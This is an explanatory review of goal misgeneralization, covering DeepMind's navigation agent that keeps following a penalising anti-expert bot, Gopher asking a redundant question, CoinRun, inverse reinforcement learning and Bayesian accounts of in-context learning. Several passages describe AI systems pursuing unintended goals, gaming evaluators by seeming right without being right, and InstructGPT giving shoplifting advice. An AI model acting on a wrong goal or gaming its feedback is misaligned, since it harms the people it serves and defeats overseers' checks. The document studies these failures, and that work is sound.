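# Agents that infer the wrong task from demonstrations, and whether the fault is a false belief or a wrong goal

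## How agents infer a task, and what counts as goal misgeneralization

Task inference means working out what one is supposed to do from evidence encountered while acting, such as a partner's behaviour, rewards, or a few worked examples. Some AI systems depend on it because nobody tells them their task, and they can infer the wrong task and then carry it out very well. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization when the feedback in training was correct but also fitted an unintended goal, which the system then competently pursues in a new situation. The two best-known cases come from the AI laboratory DeepMind.

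One example is an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in a simulated landscape in a particular order. The order changes from episode to episode, and the agent is not told what it is. For part of its training, the agent was accompanied by an "expert", a scripted bot that visited the spheres in the right order, so following the bot earned reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced the expert with an "anti-expert", a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following the bot and was penalised repeatedly, even though it also received each penalty as an input.

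The other is Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. Shah and colleagues gave it a prompt with ten example dialogues. In each, a computer asks for the values of two unknown letters in a sum and then states the result. They followed these with a sum with no unknowns, 6 + 2. Gopher responded with "What's 6?" and, after the reply 6, gave the answer 8.

### Learning at two levels

Both systems learn in two stages. Training first sets their weights, the numbers in a neural network that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. The weights then stay fixed, but the network still adapts to what is in its input or memory, such as the partner it observes or the examples in its prompt. This second stage is called in-context learning.

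Reinforcement learning trains a system by reward, and the "meta" version trains it to learn quickly. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, describe meta-reinforcement learning as two nested loops. The outer loop adjusts the system's weights over many tasks, and the inner loop adapts to the current task. Because kitchens differ, the engineers in their example train a robot cook on many of them, and it learns how to find its way around a new one.

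What the outer loop maximises is an average:

J(θ) = the mean, over tasks *M* drawn from the training distribution *p*(*M*), of the reward that the inner loop with weights θ collects in *M*

That average covers only tasks and partners drawn from *p*(*M*). If every partner in training is reliable, an inner loop that copies blindly scores at least as well as one that stops to check whether the partner knows the way.

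The inner loop's problem also has a standard formal description. The task's identity is a hidden part of the world's state, and the agent has to act on what it sees of its surroundings, its own last action and its last reward. The best policy uses either the whole history or a summary that loses nothing relevant. *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference* (2019) identifies one such summary as the posterior distribution over tasks, meaning the probability of each possible task given the evidence so far.

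Engineers can build a network that estimates this posterior explicitly, or they can give a network some memory and let training determine what it keeps. The navigation agent is the second kind. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Cultural General Intelligence Team, 2022) lists what went into it as a memory, an expert partner that drops out partway through, an attention bias towards that partner, and automatically varied worlds, but no running estimate of how probable each order is.

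The expert bot receives the correct order as an input, so it can only make movement errors, such as bumping into something or taking a clumsy path. The learning agent can also be wrong about the order, which it must find by trying spheres or copying its partner. With *n* spheres there are (*n* − 1)! cyclic orders, of which two earn rewards (some order and its reverse), so a blind guess succeeds with probability 2/(*n* − 1)!. That is one in three with four spheres and one in twelve with the five spheres used in the anti-expert test.

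Other agents have no task to infer at test time, because their goal never varied during training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Training had encoded the agent's goal, whatever it was, in its weights.

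A system that infers its task can go wrong in two ways. Training can give it a bad way of inferring, such as "do what the partner does", or its way of inferring can be reasonable but the evidence too thin. For example, Gopher's ten dialogues, taken by themselves, fit "ask for whatever is unknown" and "ask something, then answer" equally well.

*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) calls the ten dialogues "training examples". The term can mislead, because Gopher only received them as input and its weights did not change.

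### The definition

Shah and colleagues start from the fact that many different settings of a model's weights usually score well on the same training data. If two settings give the same outputs on that data but different outputs on later inputs, their training scores are identical. Which one training produces depends on the kinds of solution that the architecture and training algorithm favor (their "inductive biases") and on accidents such as the random starting weights. This explanation covers every kind of bad generalization, so they need two more notions to single out the kind that involves a goal.

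A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if one could tune it to do the task well there quickly, relative to learning the task from scratch. Tuning can mean rewriting the prompt or training further on a small amount of data. This definition is presented as provisional, understandably, since it doesn't specify how quick the tuning must be.

A model's behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if we can view it, without further tuning, as solving the corresponding task. The same behaviour is usually consistent with several goals. For example, as long as the partner is an expert, an agent that follows the partner takes the same path as one that visits the spheres in the right order.

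Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the new setting, the model still has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is inconsistent with the intended goal and consistent with some other one. For their own examples Shah and colleagues turn this into working checks:

- The model behaves well in training and badly when it meets the new setting without further tuning (misgeneralization).
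- It visibly keeps clear skills in the new setting (robust capabilities).
- There is some non-trivial task at which it is now scoring close to the optimum (an attributable goal).

The word "non-trivial" matters, since any behaviour at all is optimal at the task of behaving in exactly that way.

One of their toy examples has no neural network, and every step is visible. Alice's software assistant learns from her past bookings how much weight she gives to a flight's price, to stops and to flying at night. Twice she has picked a non-stop night flight over alternatives that all had a stop. Her real weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three, and stops most of all. But the weights +1, −5 and +2 predict the same two choices, because the weight on stops outweighs the other two. An assistant that learns the second set will book expensive night flights, and in the test case it picks the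 worst available flight by Alice's own standards. It is *capable* of serving her properly, since anyone could reset the three weights. Nobody gave it false data either, but her choices left the task underspecified, because they fitted two tasks that differ for other sets of flights.

The flight assistant stores its goal as three numbers that we can read directly, but the definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't require this. Shah and colleagues draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of predicting what a thing will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims. On their account, a model can misgeneralize its goal without representing a goal internally or having a "desire" to pursue one. So when they say the navigation agent's goal is to imitate the demonstration, they are describing its behavior and making no claim about its internal workings.

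Langosco and colleagues define the same failure for reinforcement learning only. They call the training reward the intended objective, and whatever reward the agent now appears to be maximising its behavioural objective. To decide whether it is maximising anything, they compare two explanations of the path it takes. Either the path comes from an agent with some goal *R*, or it comes from a "device", a fixed rule *d* for turning situations into moves with no goal behind it. Each explanation is an average over the possibilities it contains, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand:

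P(path | agent) = Σ P(path | *R*) × P(*R*), summed over goals *R*

P(path | device) = Σ P(path | *d*) × P(*d*), summed over rules *d*

A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and the first quantity is on average larger than the second. Langosco and colleagues tested this in a small grid of squares, where both quantities can be calculated. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 of being an agent to a policy that reliably walked to where the goal used to be, and about 0.07 to a policy that had memorised a single route and got stuck when it started from elsewhere. The calculation becomes intractable in large environments. Langosco and colleagues also say that systems with several agents do not fit the scheme naturally, which is a problem for a case that depends on a partner.

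Langosco and colleagues' definition requires only that the policy is goal-directed and scores badly. Shah and colleagues also require that the system could have done the intended task in the new setting; if it could not, they count the episode as a failure of capability. When the agent is following an anti-expert, the intended task includes noticing that the partner is useless and finding the order by trial. Shah and colleagues think the agent could do this because its inputs include past reward, which makes noticing the mistake "straightforward in principle". Their argument relies on the information available to the agent. It would be better evidence if researchers could quickly tune the agent to explore.

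Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give a more recent and stricter definition in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies are optimal for both in every training situation. An agent misgeneralizes if it is optimal for the training goal in training but, in new situations, is optimal for some other goal and does very badly by the original one. They prove that if training is ambiguous between goals that diverge far enough elsewhere, a training method with no preference among the agents that are optimal in training may produce one that misgeneralizes. They don't estimate how often this happens. The definition is an idealisation, because real networks are rarely optimal at anything, but it specifies what "fitted correct feedback" has to mean.

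### Capability failures and flawed rewards

A capability failure occurs when a system performs badly in a new situation because it can no longer do the task, whatever its goal. Shah and colleagues produced one in the same navigation agent by flipping its observations vertically. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This failure reduced the reward much less, because an agent that stands still or wanders at random usually ends with 0 or 1, whereas the agent that competently tracked the anti-expert scored far below zero.

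The remedies also differ. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a hypothetical agent that plans with two internal models, one that predicts the outcomes of its actions and one that predicts how rewarding those outcomes are. Improving the first model would probably fix some incompetence. But if the second model is biased, improving the first could make matters worse, because the agent would plan more skilfully towards the wrong goal.

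A low score alone does not show which of the two failures occurred. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore reports how policies perform on levels where the intended goal and the suspected substitute agree, and how they score on the substitute, which was not used in training. One of its test games rewards opening chests with keys. At most three chests are reachable in any level where the two goals differ, so a policy that carries more than three keys is probably collecting keys for their own sake.

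A flawed reward is a different fault, usually called specification gaming or goal misspecification. The designers reward the wrong thing, and the system earns a high reward without doing what they wanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were right, without making them right more often. In goal misgeneralization, the reward can be flawless and the system ends up scoring poorly on it, as Langosco and colleagues point out. The agent following the anti-expert, for example, loses points under the same reward it was trained on. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that one system can have both faults.

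In practice, it can be hard to tell which fault is responsible. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when someone asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues list this as a *possible* case of goal misgeneralization. Perhaps the training data contained few harmful questions, so "give an informative answer" had always fitted the feedback. But the raters had instructions to put helpfulness first. If they would have preferred the shoplifting advice, the feedback was at fault, and the case doesn't meet the definition of goal misgeneralization.

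### A false belief or a wrong goal

None of this settles how to describe a system that is mistaken about its task. Langosco and colleagues suggest that capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to understanding the reward function. That division suits CoinRun, but for an agent that has to infer its task, the reward function is another fact about the world, which the agent could get wrong while pursuing only reward. In their mathematics, Friedl and colleagues use one model for what an agent believes about the world and a separate function for what it pursues.

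Two explanations therefore fit the agent that follows the anti-expert. It may be trying to score points and believe the bot's route is correct, because every bot it met in training knew the way. Or training may have given it the goal of following the bot, in which case it would keep following even if it knew exactly how each sphere would affect its score. Similarly, Gopher may have misjudged what the ten dialogues were examples of, or it may have learned to treat asking a question as an end in itself. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization can apply whether the system has a false belief about its task or has learned a wrong goal.

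## What theory says an agent can learn from a demonstration

The flight-booking assistant of Shah and colleagues scores each flight with a weighted sum of its price, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. Alice chose twice, each time from a list of three flights, and the assistant searches for any set of weights that gives her picks the highest scores. The last two columns of the table give the scores under Alice's real weights (−1, −5, −3) and the learned ones (+1, −5, +2).

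| Flight | Price | Stops | Night | Score, real weights | Score, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List 1, Alice's pick | 7 | 0 | yes | −10 | 9 |
| List 1, rejected | 4 | 1 | yes | −12 | 1 |
| List 1, rejected | 8 | 1 | no | −13 | 3 |
| List 2, Alice's pick | 8 | 0 | yes | −11 | 10 |
| List 2, rejected | 5 | 1 | yes | −13 | 2 |
| List 2, rejected | 7 | 1 | no | −12 | 2 |

Both sets of weights put Alice's pick at the top of both lists. Write *c*, *s* and *n* for the weights on price (cost), stops and night flying. Alice's pick has to score at least as high as each flight she rejected, which gives four inequalities:

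- 7*c* + *n* ≥ 4*c* + *s* + *n*
- 7*c* + *n* ≥ 8*c* + *s*
- 8*c* + *n* ≥ 5*c* + *s* + *n*
- 8*c* + *n* ≥ 7*c* + *s*

The first and third both simplify to *s* ≤ 3*c*, the second to *s* ≤ *n* − *c*, and the fourth to *s* ≤ *n* + *c*. Each sets only an upper limit on *s*, so a low enough *s* satisfies all four whatever *c* and *n* are, and we cannot tell from Alice's choices whether she likes or dislikes paying more. We cannot even tell that she dislikes stops, because the weights +1, +2 and +5, which describe someone who enjoys stops but enjoys expensive night flights more, also satisfy all four.

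The learned weights worked badly for Alice on the test list. They differ most clearly from her real weights on pairs of non-stop flights, where *s* drops out and only *c* and *n* matter. Neither of Alice's lists contained such a pair. More bookings of the same kind would not help, because when Alice picks the only non-stop flight on a list, her choice only adds another upper bound on *s*. One choice between two non-stop day flights would be more informative than a hundred of those bookings, because if she took the cheaper one, *c* could not be positive.

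### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

The assistant's problem is a case of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward an agent is maximising from the agent's behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of all rewards for which an observed policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) is optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives two reasons why that set can be infinite. If the reward is the same whatever the agent does, every policy is optimal, including the one observed. Multiplying a reward by a positive number also doesn't change which behaviour it favours. Both reasons apply to Alice, since weights of zero satisfy all four inequalities, and any solution still satisfies them when doubled.

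The ambiguity goes beyond these trivial cases. According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), behaviour determines the reward only once a value function is chosen. This function gives the total reward that the agent expects from each situation onwards. An observer can choose any value function and still find a reward that fits the behaviour.

Not all of this ambiguity matters in practice. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that finding a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one is enough for computing an optimal policy. The paper mainly models what a learner can work out in the limit of infinite data, so more observations from the same source would not remove the ambiguity it describes.

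Observing behaviour under different conditions can remove this ambiguity. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) considers a person with a fixed background reward, to which each task adds its own reward. An observer cannot identify the background reward from one task. But two candidates lead to the same optimal behaviour in every task only if they differ by the same constant in every state, which has no effect on behaviour. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* contains a similar result for two agents that have the same reward but discount the future differently, or whose actions affect the world differently. Under certain conditions, only one reward fits both agents.

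These results assume that the demonstrator behaves optimally. That assumption is safe for an expert bot in the sphere world, but a learner that applies it to an anti-expert will reason correctly and still conclude that the penalised order is the rewarded one. If the learner drops the assumption, it has to infer the demonstrator's knowledge as well as its goal, and behaviour alone may not be enough to separate the two.

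### When training cannot separate two goals

The same problem arises when designers train an agent and hope that it acquires the goal they intended. Friedl and colleagues call training ambiguous if its goal *U* has exactly the same optimal policies as some rival goal *Ũ* in every training situation.

This requirement is stricter than the one in inverse reinforcement learning, where a reward only has to make the observed behaviour one of the best options. A constant reward meets the weaker requirement but not the stricter one, because it makes every policy optimal and *U* normally does not. Alice's real weights and the learned ones meet the stricter requirement on her two lists, since both rank the same single flight first.

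The situation this definition describes is harmless unless *Ũ* "substantially diverges" from *U*, which means that there is some possible situation in which every policy that is optimal for *Ũ* does very badly as measured by *U*. Friedl and colleagues don't set a threshold for "very badly".

Their result is that such training may produce an agent with the wrong goal. To see why, consider an agent that is optimal for *Ũ* everywhere. In the training situations it is also optimal for *U*, because the same policies are optimal for both goals there, so a training method with no preference among optimal agents may return it. Where the goals diverge, the agent skilfully pursues *Ũ* instead of *U*. More correct feedback from the training situations cannot rule this agent out, because it is already optimal for *U* in them.

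One of their examples is a model trained to label code as correct or incorrect, using a human engineer's labels. If every training label is right, "give the correct label" and "give the label the engineer would give" are both optimal in training. They lead to different labels for code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

Training data that fits two goals equally well is enough to create this risk, but the risk can also arise when the data distinguishes the goals. In a small grid game by Shah and colleagues, an agent gains a point for each apple and loses a point when a monster hits it. It can also pick up shields, which protect it but are worth no points. They trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In episodes of 200 steps, when the monsters were often gone, that agent collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent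 trained on the long episodes. The training data did distinguish the goals, since apples brought reward and shields never did. But an agent that preferred shields scored well enough in 25 steps that training left much of that preference in place.

### Bayesian task inference

The inequalities in the flight example only separate possible weights from impossible ones. An agent that must act also needs to know how plausible each remaining task is. One remedy Shah and colleagues discuss is to keep every function that fits the training data and defer to a human where those functions disagree. They warn that requiring unanimity could make a system too cautious, and that the result of averaging over the functions depends heavily on the chosen prior.

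Bayes' rule does the averaging. For each possible task:

P(task | evidence) = P(evidence | task) × P(task) / P(evidence)

P(task) is the prior, and the left-hand side is the posterior. Dividing the formula for one task by the formula for another gives a version that is easier to use:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence | first task) / P(evidence | second task)

If both tasks predicted the evidence equally well, the last ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, illustrate this with the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4. The next number could be 5, but it could also be 29, because *t*⁴ − 10*t*³ + 35*t*² − 49*t* + 24 gives 1, 2, 3 and 4 for *t* = 1 to 4 and 29 for *t* = 5. Both rules fit the four numbers perfectly, and people expect 5 only because they find the simpler rule more plausible to begin with.

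An agent learning from a demonstration has to consider the partner as well as the task, because the partner's actions are informative only to the extent that the partner knew something about the task. If a bot goes from the yellow sphere to the purple one, that is strong evidence for that order if the bot knows the order, no evidence if it wanders at random, and evidence against that order if it is an anti-expert. Ortega and colleagues make a related distinction in their mathematics for agents. The agent chose its own past actions without knowing the task, so they cannot count as evidence about it, but the observations that followed can.

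### How training over many tasks produces Bayesian behaviour

A network with memory can learn to make these updates without anyone programming them in. Ortega and colleagues explain why, starting with prediction. Training draws a task at random and generates a sequence from it, and the network predicts each next item. The cost of a prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the item that actually came. Nobody tells the network which task it is facing. After any given history, though, the next items arrive in the proportions that Bayes' rule implies, because a history comes more often from the tasks that make it likely. The cost is lowest, on average, if the network outputs those proportions:

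P(next item | history) = Σ P(task | history) × P(next item | task, history), summed over tasks

The prior in this calculation is how often each task comes up in training.

If a network must predict the tosses of a coin whose bias is unknown, and every bias is equally likely beforehand, the correct probability of heads on the next toss is (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2). The network therefore needs to store only those two counts. When Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on sequences of ten tosses, a plot of its memory states looked very much like the grid of counts that the theory predicts.

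Agents that act are trained to maximize reward instead of minimizing prediction loss. The best possible agent is "Bayes-optimal", meaning it earns the highest average reward over the training tasks. It explores when it expects the information to increase later reward by more than the reward it gives up by exploring.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on 14 small problems for which they could compute the exact optimum. Ten were prediction problems and four were "bandits", in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two arms, like those of slot machines, and has to find out which pays better. The researchers trained ten networks on each problem and found the networks' behaviour virtually indistinguishable from the optimum.

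The researchers also trained another network to translate between the memory states of a trained agent and those of the Bayes-optimal one. The Bayes-optimal agent simulated the trained networks well, but in one direction its translated states did not always reproduce the outputs accurately. This is probably because the networks store more than they need. For example, a network may store heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads differently, even though both call for the same prediction. Even untrained networks had memory states that translated well in some cases, so a match between states is weak evidence unless the outputs match too.

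As Mikulik and colleagues state, the result requires that the network can represent the optimal policy and that training converges to it. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) repeats both conditions and notes that earlier work has confirmed the result for recurrent networks and for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. None of the 14 problems involved a partner. In a 3D world with obstacles, nobody can compute the exact optimum to compare an agent against.

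### How many penalties it takes to doubt a partner

Suppose a Bayesian agent is following a partner that may be an expert or an anti-expert, and starts with a prior probability of one in a million that the partner is an anti-expert. At each sphere, the agent gets a penalty with probability 0.99 if the partner is an anti-expert and 0.01 if it is an expert. These numbers are made up for illustration. The outcomes are independent given the partner's type, so each penalty multiplies the odds of an anti-expert by 0.99/0.01 = 99.

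| Penalties so far | Odds of an anti-expert | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | about 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 2 | about 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 3 | about 1 to 1 | 49% |
| 4 | about 96 to 1 | 99% |

An agent that only wants reward might stop following before the odds are even, if trying other spheres loses it little reward. Either way, it needs only a handful of penalties, and a much smaller prior hardly changes that number. With a prior of one in a trillion, the odds are roughly even after six penalties.

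The calculation is more sensitive to how the agent accounts for penalties. If it expects a penalty half the time even when following an expert, perhaps because it often brushes against the wrong sphere, each penalty multiplies the odds by only 1.98, and it takes about twenty penalties to move the odds from one in a million to even. Penalties with a common cause, such as one misreading of the partner's route, would also count for less than independent ones.

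With a prior of exactly zero, the odds are 0 × 99 × 99 × 99 and so on, which is zero however many penalties there are, so the agent never changes its mind. A tiny nonzero prior only delays the change slightly.

### Why the guarantee stops at the edge of training

A network's prior comes from its training, and every bot that the DeepMind navigation agent met in training was an expert. The Bayes-optimal agent has the best average performance over that training distribution. It would attribute every penalty to an accident while following an expert, never to the partner being an anti-expert.

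Ortega and colleagues give a bound that shows how much depends on the prior being above zero. It concerns a Bayesian predictor's excess cost compared with a predictor that knew the true task all along. Over *t* observations, the average excess is at most:

(1/*t*) × log(1/P(true task))

With a prior of one in a million and natural logarithms, the total excess is at most about 13.8, however long the sequence. The limit grows without bound as the prior approaches zero, and at zero there is no guarantee.

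A real network may not behave like this ideal agent. Training hardly constrains what it does after a long run of penalties, because such runs almost never occur when it follows experts. Ortega and colleagues say that a network's response to combinations of input and memory that did not occur in training depends on how well it generalizes. The theory therefore allows a network trained only with good partners to behave as if its prior for bad ones were zero, but does not predict this.

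Adding a few bad partners to training might not be enough either. If one partner in a million were an anti-expert, a run of 100,000 episodes would probably contain none, and even in a longer run those episodes would contribute about a millionth of the average score. The ideal agent for that distribution gives up on its partner after three or four penalties, but training would provide very little reward for learning to do so.

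Even perfect convergence would not make the agent cautious in unfamiliar situations. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes Bayes-optimal agents as "ambiguity-neutral", since they act in new situations as if the uncertainty were known. People often behave differently when they recognise that they lack knowledge. The paper proposes changes to meta-training that make agents sensitive to their own ignorance, and finds that the changes work in basic decision-making experiments. Ortega and colleagues trace the problem to the objective, because maximising an average ignores how widely outcomes vary and so leaves a strategy brittle when its model of the world is wrong.

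### Language models as Bayesian learners

Language models aren't trained on an explicit series of separate tasks, but ordinary text may provide something similar. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) starts from the long-range coherence of documents. A biography remains a biography from one sentence to the next, so a model has to infer what kind of text it is reading to predict the later words well. Given a prompt of examples, the model likewise infers the hidden "concept" they share.

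Xie and colleagues built a small artificial dataset with this structure, and both transformers and recurrent networks trained on it showed in-context learning. As in large models, the order of the examples affected the results, and giving no examples sometimes worked better than giving a few. The experiment shows that training on coherent documents can produce in-context learning, but it doesn't establish that large models acquire it this way.

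On this account, Gopher asked a redundant question because its ten dialogues fit "ask only for unknowns" and "always ask something" equally well. The ratio in Bayes' rule is therefore about 1, and ten more dialogues of the same kind would not change that. Which task the model follows depends on its prior and on any written instructions.

Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, give a similar case. A prompt pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, then asks about the USA. Both examples fit "capital" and "largest city", so Washington and New York are both reasonable answers. If the examples are Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul, "capital" is ruled out. They also prove an upper bound on a model's error on a prompt unlike those it was trained on:

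error ≤ a constant × κ^(L²) × the worst error on training prompts

Here κ is greater than 1 and grows with the distance between the new prompt and the training prompts. *L* measures how sharply the error can change along a path between these prompts, and Tong and colleagues expect it to be large when the examples leave the task ambiguous. The upper bound limits how large the error can be, but a model may do far better. Later in the analysis, they assume that every possible task has a prior above zero, which may not hold for an agent that has only encountered experts.

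In the newest theoretical support, *Diffusion Transformers Are Provably Optimal In-Context Generators*, Fu, Wakayama and colleagues (2026) study a different kind of model, transformers that produce an output, such as an image or a robot's movement, by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. They argue that when the examples fit several tasks, a model should generate each output in proportion to its posterior probability rather than settle on one task. They prove that a large enough model of this type can learn to do so from finite training data. They also separate two sources of error. More pretraining and computation reduce the error in the model's general rule for turning examples into outputs, but in general cannot remove the uncertainty that a short prompt leaves about the task.

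The proof assumes that the test task comes from the same distribution as the pretraining tasks, and that the final query comes from the same source as the examples. The anti-expert doesn't meet the first condition, and Gopher's prompt doesn't meet the second, because every example had two unknowns and the test sum had none.

The main evidence against the Bayesian account comes from a test of internal consistency. Suppose a Bayesian predictor sees a series of coin tosses whose order carries no information, and gives heads a 60% chance on the next toss. Its forecast for the toss after that must also be 60%, once averaged over the possible results of the next toss using its own probabilities. New results can move the forecast either way, but the predictor cannot expect them to raise or lower it on average. This is the martingale property. *AutoElicit* (2024) reports work from the same year which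 found that large language models violate this property and concluded that their in-context learning is not Bayesian.

That counts against the claim that the models carry out exact Bayesian updates, but less against the looser claim that examples shift a model's weight among tasks it learned in pretraining. The theory implies exact updates only for a fully converged network on data like its training data. The order of items usually matters in ordinary text, so training on it may do little to teach a model that order doesn't matter in a list of coin tosses.

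## The trained agent that keeps following an anti-expert

The theory does not determine what a network trained only with experts will do when it meets a bad partner, so researchers have to test it. The best-known experiments use DeepMind's navigation agent. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (2023), Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues set out to build an agent that could watch another player, learn what was worth doing and keep doing it after the player left, an ability they call cultural transmission. An earlier preprint on the same agent, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, describes several of the tests in more detail.

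The agent's tendency to follow bad partners was a side effect that Shah and colleagues say they did not design, whereas they deliberately built many of their other examples to show goal misgeneralization. This case is therefore better evidence that the failure can arise by accident, though a single case is weak evidence of how often it does.

### The game

The agent plays in GoalCycle3D, a simulated world of square, sometimes bumpy terrain with obstacles to walk round or jump over. At the start of each episode, the software places coloured spheres at random and draws a hidden order for visiting them. The order is a cycle, so after the last sphere a player goes back to the first and starts another lap. Laps in the opposite direction earn just as much. The scoring works as follows:

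- The first sphere that a player enters in an episode always earns +1.
- After that, a sphere earns +1 if it comes next in the rewarded order, in the direction the player is already going.
- A wrong sphere costs 1 point, and the player continues as if that sphere were its first, so both directions are open again.
- Re-entering the sphere that the player has just left earns 0.

A blind guess at the order of five spheres is right only one time in twelve, and skipping spheres does not help. If the rewarded order is A, B, C, D, E, a player that goes A, B, C and back to A gets a penalty at every return to A, because D should have come next. The supplement to *Learning Few-Shot Imitation as Cultural Transmission* reports an expert bot's average score over 20 runs for loops of different lengths in a large, flat world. The middle column of the table gives the score for each lap, calculated from the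 rules.

| Spheres in the loop | Points per lap, after the first lap | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 + 1 = 0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | −1 + 1 + 1 = 1 | 8.3 |
| 4 | −1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 2 | 12.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 23.5 |

An anti-expert always chooses a wrong sphere to enter next, so an agent that follows it closely earns 1 point for the first sphere and loses 1 for each later one. The bot in the last row entered about 24 spheres. An agent that followed an anti-expert into that many would score about −22.

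An agent that finds the order by trial loses far fewer points. Five spheres make ten pairs, and five of those pairs are neighbours in the rewarded order. Suppose the agent never repeats a step between two spheres that has lost it a point, and never turns straight back after a correct step. Each penalty then rules out a new pair, and only five pairs are wrong, so, barring accidents, the agent can lose at most five points in the whole episode.

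### How the agent learned to play

The developers named the agent MEDAL-ADR after its components: memory (M), an expert partner (E), dropout of that partner (D), an attention loss (AL) and automatic domain randomisation (ADR), a curriculum that adapts the difficulty of the tasks.

The agent senses its surroundings with a 14 × 14 grid of rays cast in all directions, instead of a camera. Each ray returns the type of object it hits, the distance and, for spheres, the colour. The network also receives the reward from the previous time step. These inputs feed into a memory of 512 units, whose output the developers call the agent's "belief". That name does not establish whether the network represents anything about the order or about its partner.

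At each step of a training episode, the expert bot switches between visible and hidden with a small probability. An episode has 1,800 steps, and the curriculum lets this probability range from 2/1,800 to 40/1,800, so the bot switches about 2 to 40 times per episode on average. While the bot is hidden, the agent can earn points only by remembering the order or finding it by trial and error.

The attention loss is an extra training objective that requires the network to predict, from the contents of its memory, where the partner is relative to the agent. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* weights this objective ten times as heavily as the main one, and reports that a higher weight made the agent pay more attention to the expert. The developers did not reward the agent for following, but they did train it to keep track of its partner.

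All of these ingredients mattered. Bhoopchand and colleagues trained agents that lacked either the memory, the partner or the attention loss, in a small world with five spheres, and all of them scored zero. The agent that never had a partner learned to stay away from the spheres, probably because moving between them at random loses points. After a wrong sphere, two of the four other spheres are correct, so a random next step breaks even on average. After a correct sphere, only one of the other four is correct, so a random step loses half a point on average. Over a long random walk, an agent loses about 0.2 points per sphere, while an agent that stands still loses nothing.

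Copying was worth learning only because the order is hidden. The supplement to *Learning Few-Shot Imitation as Cultural Transmission* argues that the partner's behaviour would add nothing if an agent could observe everything that determines its reward and learn a separate value for every situation. In GoalCycle3D, the expert's route gives the agent information about the order that it cannot get by looking around.

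### Measuring what the agent takes from the expert

To tell whether an agent is using its partner, the developers compare its scores in three versions of the same task. *A*_full is its score when the expert is present throughout, *A*_half its score when the expert leaves halfway, and *A*_solo its score when it is alone from the start. *E* is the expert's own score. The cultural transmission metric is:

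CT = ½ × (*A*_full − *A*_solo)/*E* + ½ × (*A*_half − *A*_solo)/*E*

Three idealised agents show what the values mean.

| Agent | *A*_full | *A*_half | *A*_solo | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the same with or without the expert | *S* | *S* | *S* | 0 |
| Follows, but remembers nothing | *E* | *E*/2 | 0 | ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75 |
| Follows, and remembers the order | *E* | *E* | 0 | ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 |

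Values in between are ambiguous. An agent that scores at 80% of the expert's rate while following and 60% once alone has *A*_full = 0.8*E* and *A*_half = 0.7*E*. It also gets 0.75, although it follows imperfectly and remembers a good deal.

The metric also has two properties that matter for the tests with bad partners. First, every partner in it is an expert, so an agent that copies anybody can score as high as one that would drop an unreliable partner. Second, a high value requires the agent to do badly alone. If the agent never outscores the expert, *A*_full and *A*_half are at most *E*, and so:

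CT ≤ 1 − *A*_solo/*E*

The value can then be 0.75 or more only if the agent, when alone, earns at most a quarter of what the expert earns.

### Four phases of training

Bhoopchand and colleagues first trained an agent without the adaptive curriculum, on four spheres in a small, empty world. The agent went through four phases:

1. It learned to move around and explored, with little improvement in its score.
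2. It learned to follow the expert, and the metric rose to 0.75, the value for following without memory.
3. It learned to remember the order and to keep going when the expert was hidden. The metric approached 1.
4. It became independent. The metric fell back towards 0 while the score continued to rise.

In the fourth phase, the agent tries spheres, works out the correct cyclic order from the results and then keeps to it, whether or not the bot is there. It outscores the bot, which steers for the centre of each sphere although touching the edge is enough.

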